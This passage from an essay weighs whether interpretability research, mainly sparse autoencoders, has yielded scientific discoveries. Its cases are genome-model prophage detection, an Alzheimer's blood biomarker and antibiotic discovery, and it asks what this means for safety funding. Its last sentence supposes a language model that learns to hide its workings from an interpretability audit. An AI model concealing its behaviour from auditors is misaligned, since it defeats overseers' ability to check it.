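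All of these are rediscoveries, partly because of how the researchers searched. Arc Institute's *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer*, a website for browsing the features, ranks them by how accurately they identify known genomic concepts. This is a sensible way to check an SAE, but a feature for something unknown to biology would rank low. *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* also used known concepts and found SAE features more interpretable than Evo 2's raw activations in 42 of 55 evaluations.

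The prophage feature has since had an independent test. Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026), in *LAMBDA*, used it to search 80 bacterial genomes containing 386 known prophages. They scored it with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

$$\text{MCC}=\frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

*TP* and *TN* count the correct positive and negative answers, and *FP* and *FN* count the false alarms and misses. Perfect detection scores 1 and guessing scores about 0. Plain accuracy would be misleading because most bacterial DNA isn't viral, so a detector that never reported a prophage would usually be right.

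The SAE feature scored 0.636. A classifier trained on Evo 2's activations scored 0.680, and geNomad, an existing tool that also compares DNA with known genes, scored 0.794. Even a classifier based on a much smaller model (110 million parameters, compared with Evo 2's 7 billion) scored slightly higher than the feature, at 0.658. The feature worked well on some genomes but gave noisy or misleading signals on others.

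The feature came close to the classifiers even though the SAE learned it without any labelled prophages. geNomad is still the better choice for anyone who only wants to find prophages. An SAE feature could be more useful for unfamiliar viruses, which tools that rely on known genes tend to miss, but the study didn't test the feature on them separately.

*LAMBDA* did produce new hypotheses, but from ordinary classifiers rather than from studying features. It pooled the predictions of several genome models and found 305 regions that weren't on the list of known prophages. It then examined the genes in each region and classified 22 of the regions as likely prophages.

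### A blood test for Alzheimer's disease

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (2026) describes a hypothesis that has passed a first test on independent data. It concerns Pleiades, a model built by the company Prima Mente and trained on human DNA and methylation, the chemical tags that help control which genes are active. A classifier that used Pleiades's activations on loose DNA fragments from blood could distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from people without it.

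Previous research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation, so Goodfire expected methylation to be the main signal. Probes showed that the activations contained information about both methylation and fragment length, but didn't show which of the two the classifier used. Goodfire then trained an SAE and calculated how much each feature contributed to the classifier's answers. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.

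To test this lead, Goodfire built a much simpler classifier that didn't use Pleiades. Seven measurements of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome gave 2,478 candidate features. Goodfire drew 100 resamples of its data on 81 people and kept the 11 features selected in at least 90 of them. It built similar classifiers from methylation and from estimates of which cell types the DNA came from, and tested all the classifiers on 25 people from a separate study.

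| Measurements | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The AUROC is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person, so random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. If 12 of the 25 people had Alzheimer's, there would be 156 pairs of one patient and one healthy person, and a classifier with an AUROC of 0.78 would rank about 122 of them correctly.

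Fragment length therefore did better than chance on people who weren't in the classifier's training data, but the intervals are too wide to show that it is better than methylation. Goodfire also warns that fragment length might reflect how the data was collected instead of the disease, and says tests on larger groups are under way. I would need those results before counting this as a confirmed discovery.

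It's also unclear how much the SAE contributed. Cancer researchers already use fragment length to detect tumours, so someone might have tried it on Alzheimer's using ordinary statistics. Goodfire could also have used a simpler method to find out what the classifier relied on, such as giving it fragments of equal length and measuring how much worse it did. The SAE did save the researchers from guessing which of many possible signals to try first.

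### A new family of antibiotics

In 2023, Felix Wong, James Collins and colleagues at MIT tested about 39,000 compounds for antibiotic activity, trained neural networks on the results, and used them to predict the activity of 12 million more. To explain the predictions, they searched each promising molecule for a small part that the networks predicted would be active on its own. They then grouped molecules that shared such a part into possible new families of antibiotics. They tested 283 compounds in the laboratory, and one of the families reduced drug-resistant bacterial infections in mice.

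This is a confirmed discovery, and explaining the networks' predictions helped the researchers find it. But they explained the predictions with a black-box method, changing the input and observing the output. They didn't need features, circuits or any other account of the networks' internal workings, so the result can't be credited to the reverse-engineering programme.

### What this adds to the spinoff argument

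Partial understanding may be more useful in science than in safety. A biologist can use an SAE that misses most of what a model has learned, as long as it leads to a few hypotheses worth testing. If one is wrong, the result is a failed experiment. Such an SAE is less useful to a safety auditor who has to rule out dangerous tendencies.

The scientific results also depended on only a small part of the reverse-engineering programme. The protein, genome and Alzheimer's studies used SAEs, which the programme made popular. The AlphaZero study contrasted activations, and *Unsupervised Methods for Concept Discovery in AlphaZero* compares this to representation engineering, the approach Dan Hendrycks favours over tracing circuits. On its *Life Sciences* page, Goodfire calls the Alzheimer's result the "first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model.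 This is generous, because Goodfire identified the signal the classifier relied on but did not explain how Pleiades computes it.

Other funders have good reasons to pay for this work. Goodfire describes Prima Mente as a customer that wanted help choosing which of thousands of candidate biomarkers to study in the lab, finding drug targets, and improving its model. Prima Mente has also won a prize from the Alzheimer's Disease Data Initiative for a different system, which simulates lab experiments. A separate AI model has already identified new markers for the stage of Alzheimer's before symptoms appear, according to MIT's Picower Institute.

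This interest is evidence that the results are valuable, and it meets Alvin Weinberg's test that the fields expecting to benefit should help to pay. Safety funders therefore don't need to pay for applying SAEs to biology, though they may still deserve credit for making SAEs available. Biologists can easily adopt a published SAE design. For example, *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* (2026) reused one from earlier protein research, with a dictionary of only 10,240 features, to study how small antibodies withstand heat. Without the programme, biologists might have taken years to try this, or they might have adapted older sparse coding methods.

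A blood test for Alzheimer's wouldn't make AI any safer, so these results don't support the claim that spinoffs are insurance against AGI arriving early. They could support the claim that spinoffs are enough to justify the programme. In the earlier invented example, where 80% of the spinoffs' value would have come anyway, the programme was worth 9 and direct work on safety tools was worth 12. Scientific benefits worth another 10, with the same share coming anyway, would raise the programme's value to 11, though a funder who cared only about safety would still value it at 9.

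Scientific models may still help safety research indirectly. Goodfire argues that they are a good place to test interpretability methods because researchers can check their findings against facts about the physical world. For example, the prophage feature's label seemed right, but biologists had already mapped hundreds of prophages, so *LAMBDA* could show that the label was unreliable on some genomes. Nobody has a comparable map of where a language model is being deceptive. An SAE that failed such tests on DNA would be a poor choice for a safety audit, though one that passed could still fail on a language model that had learned to hide what it was doing.
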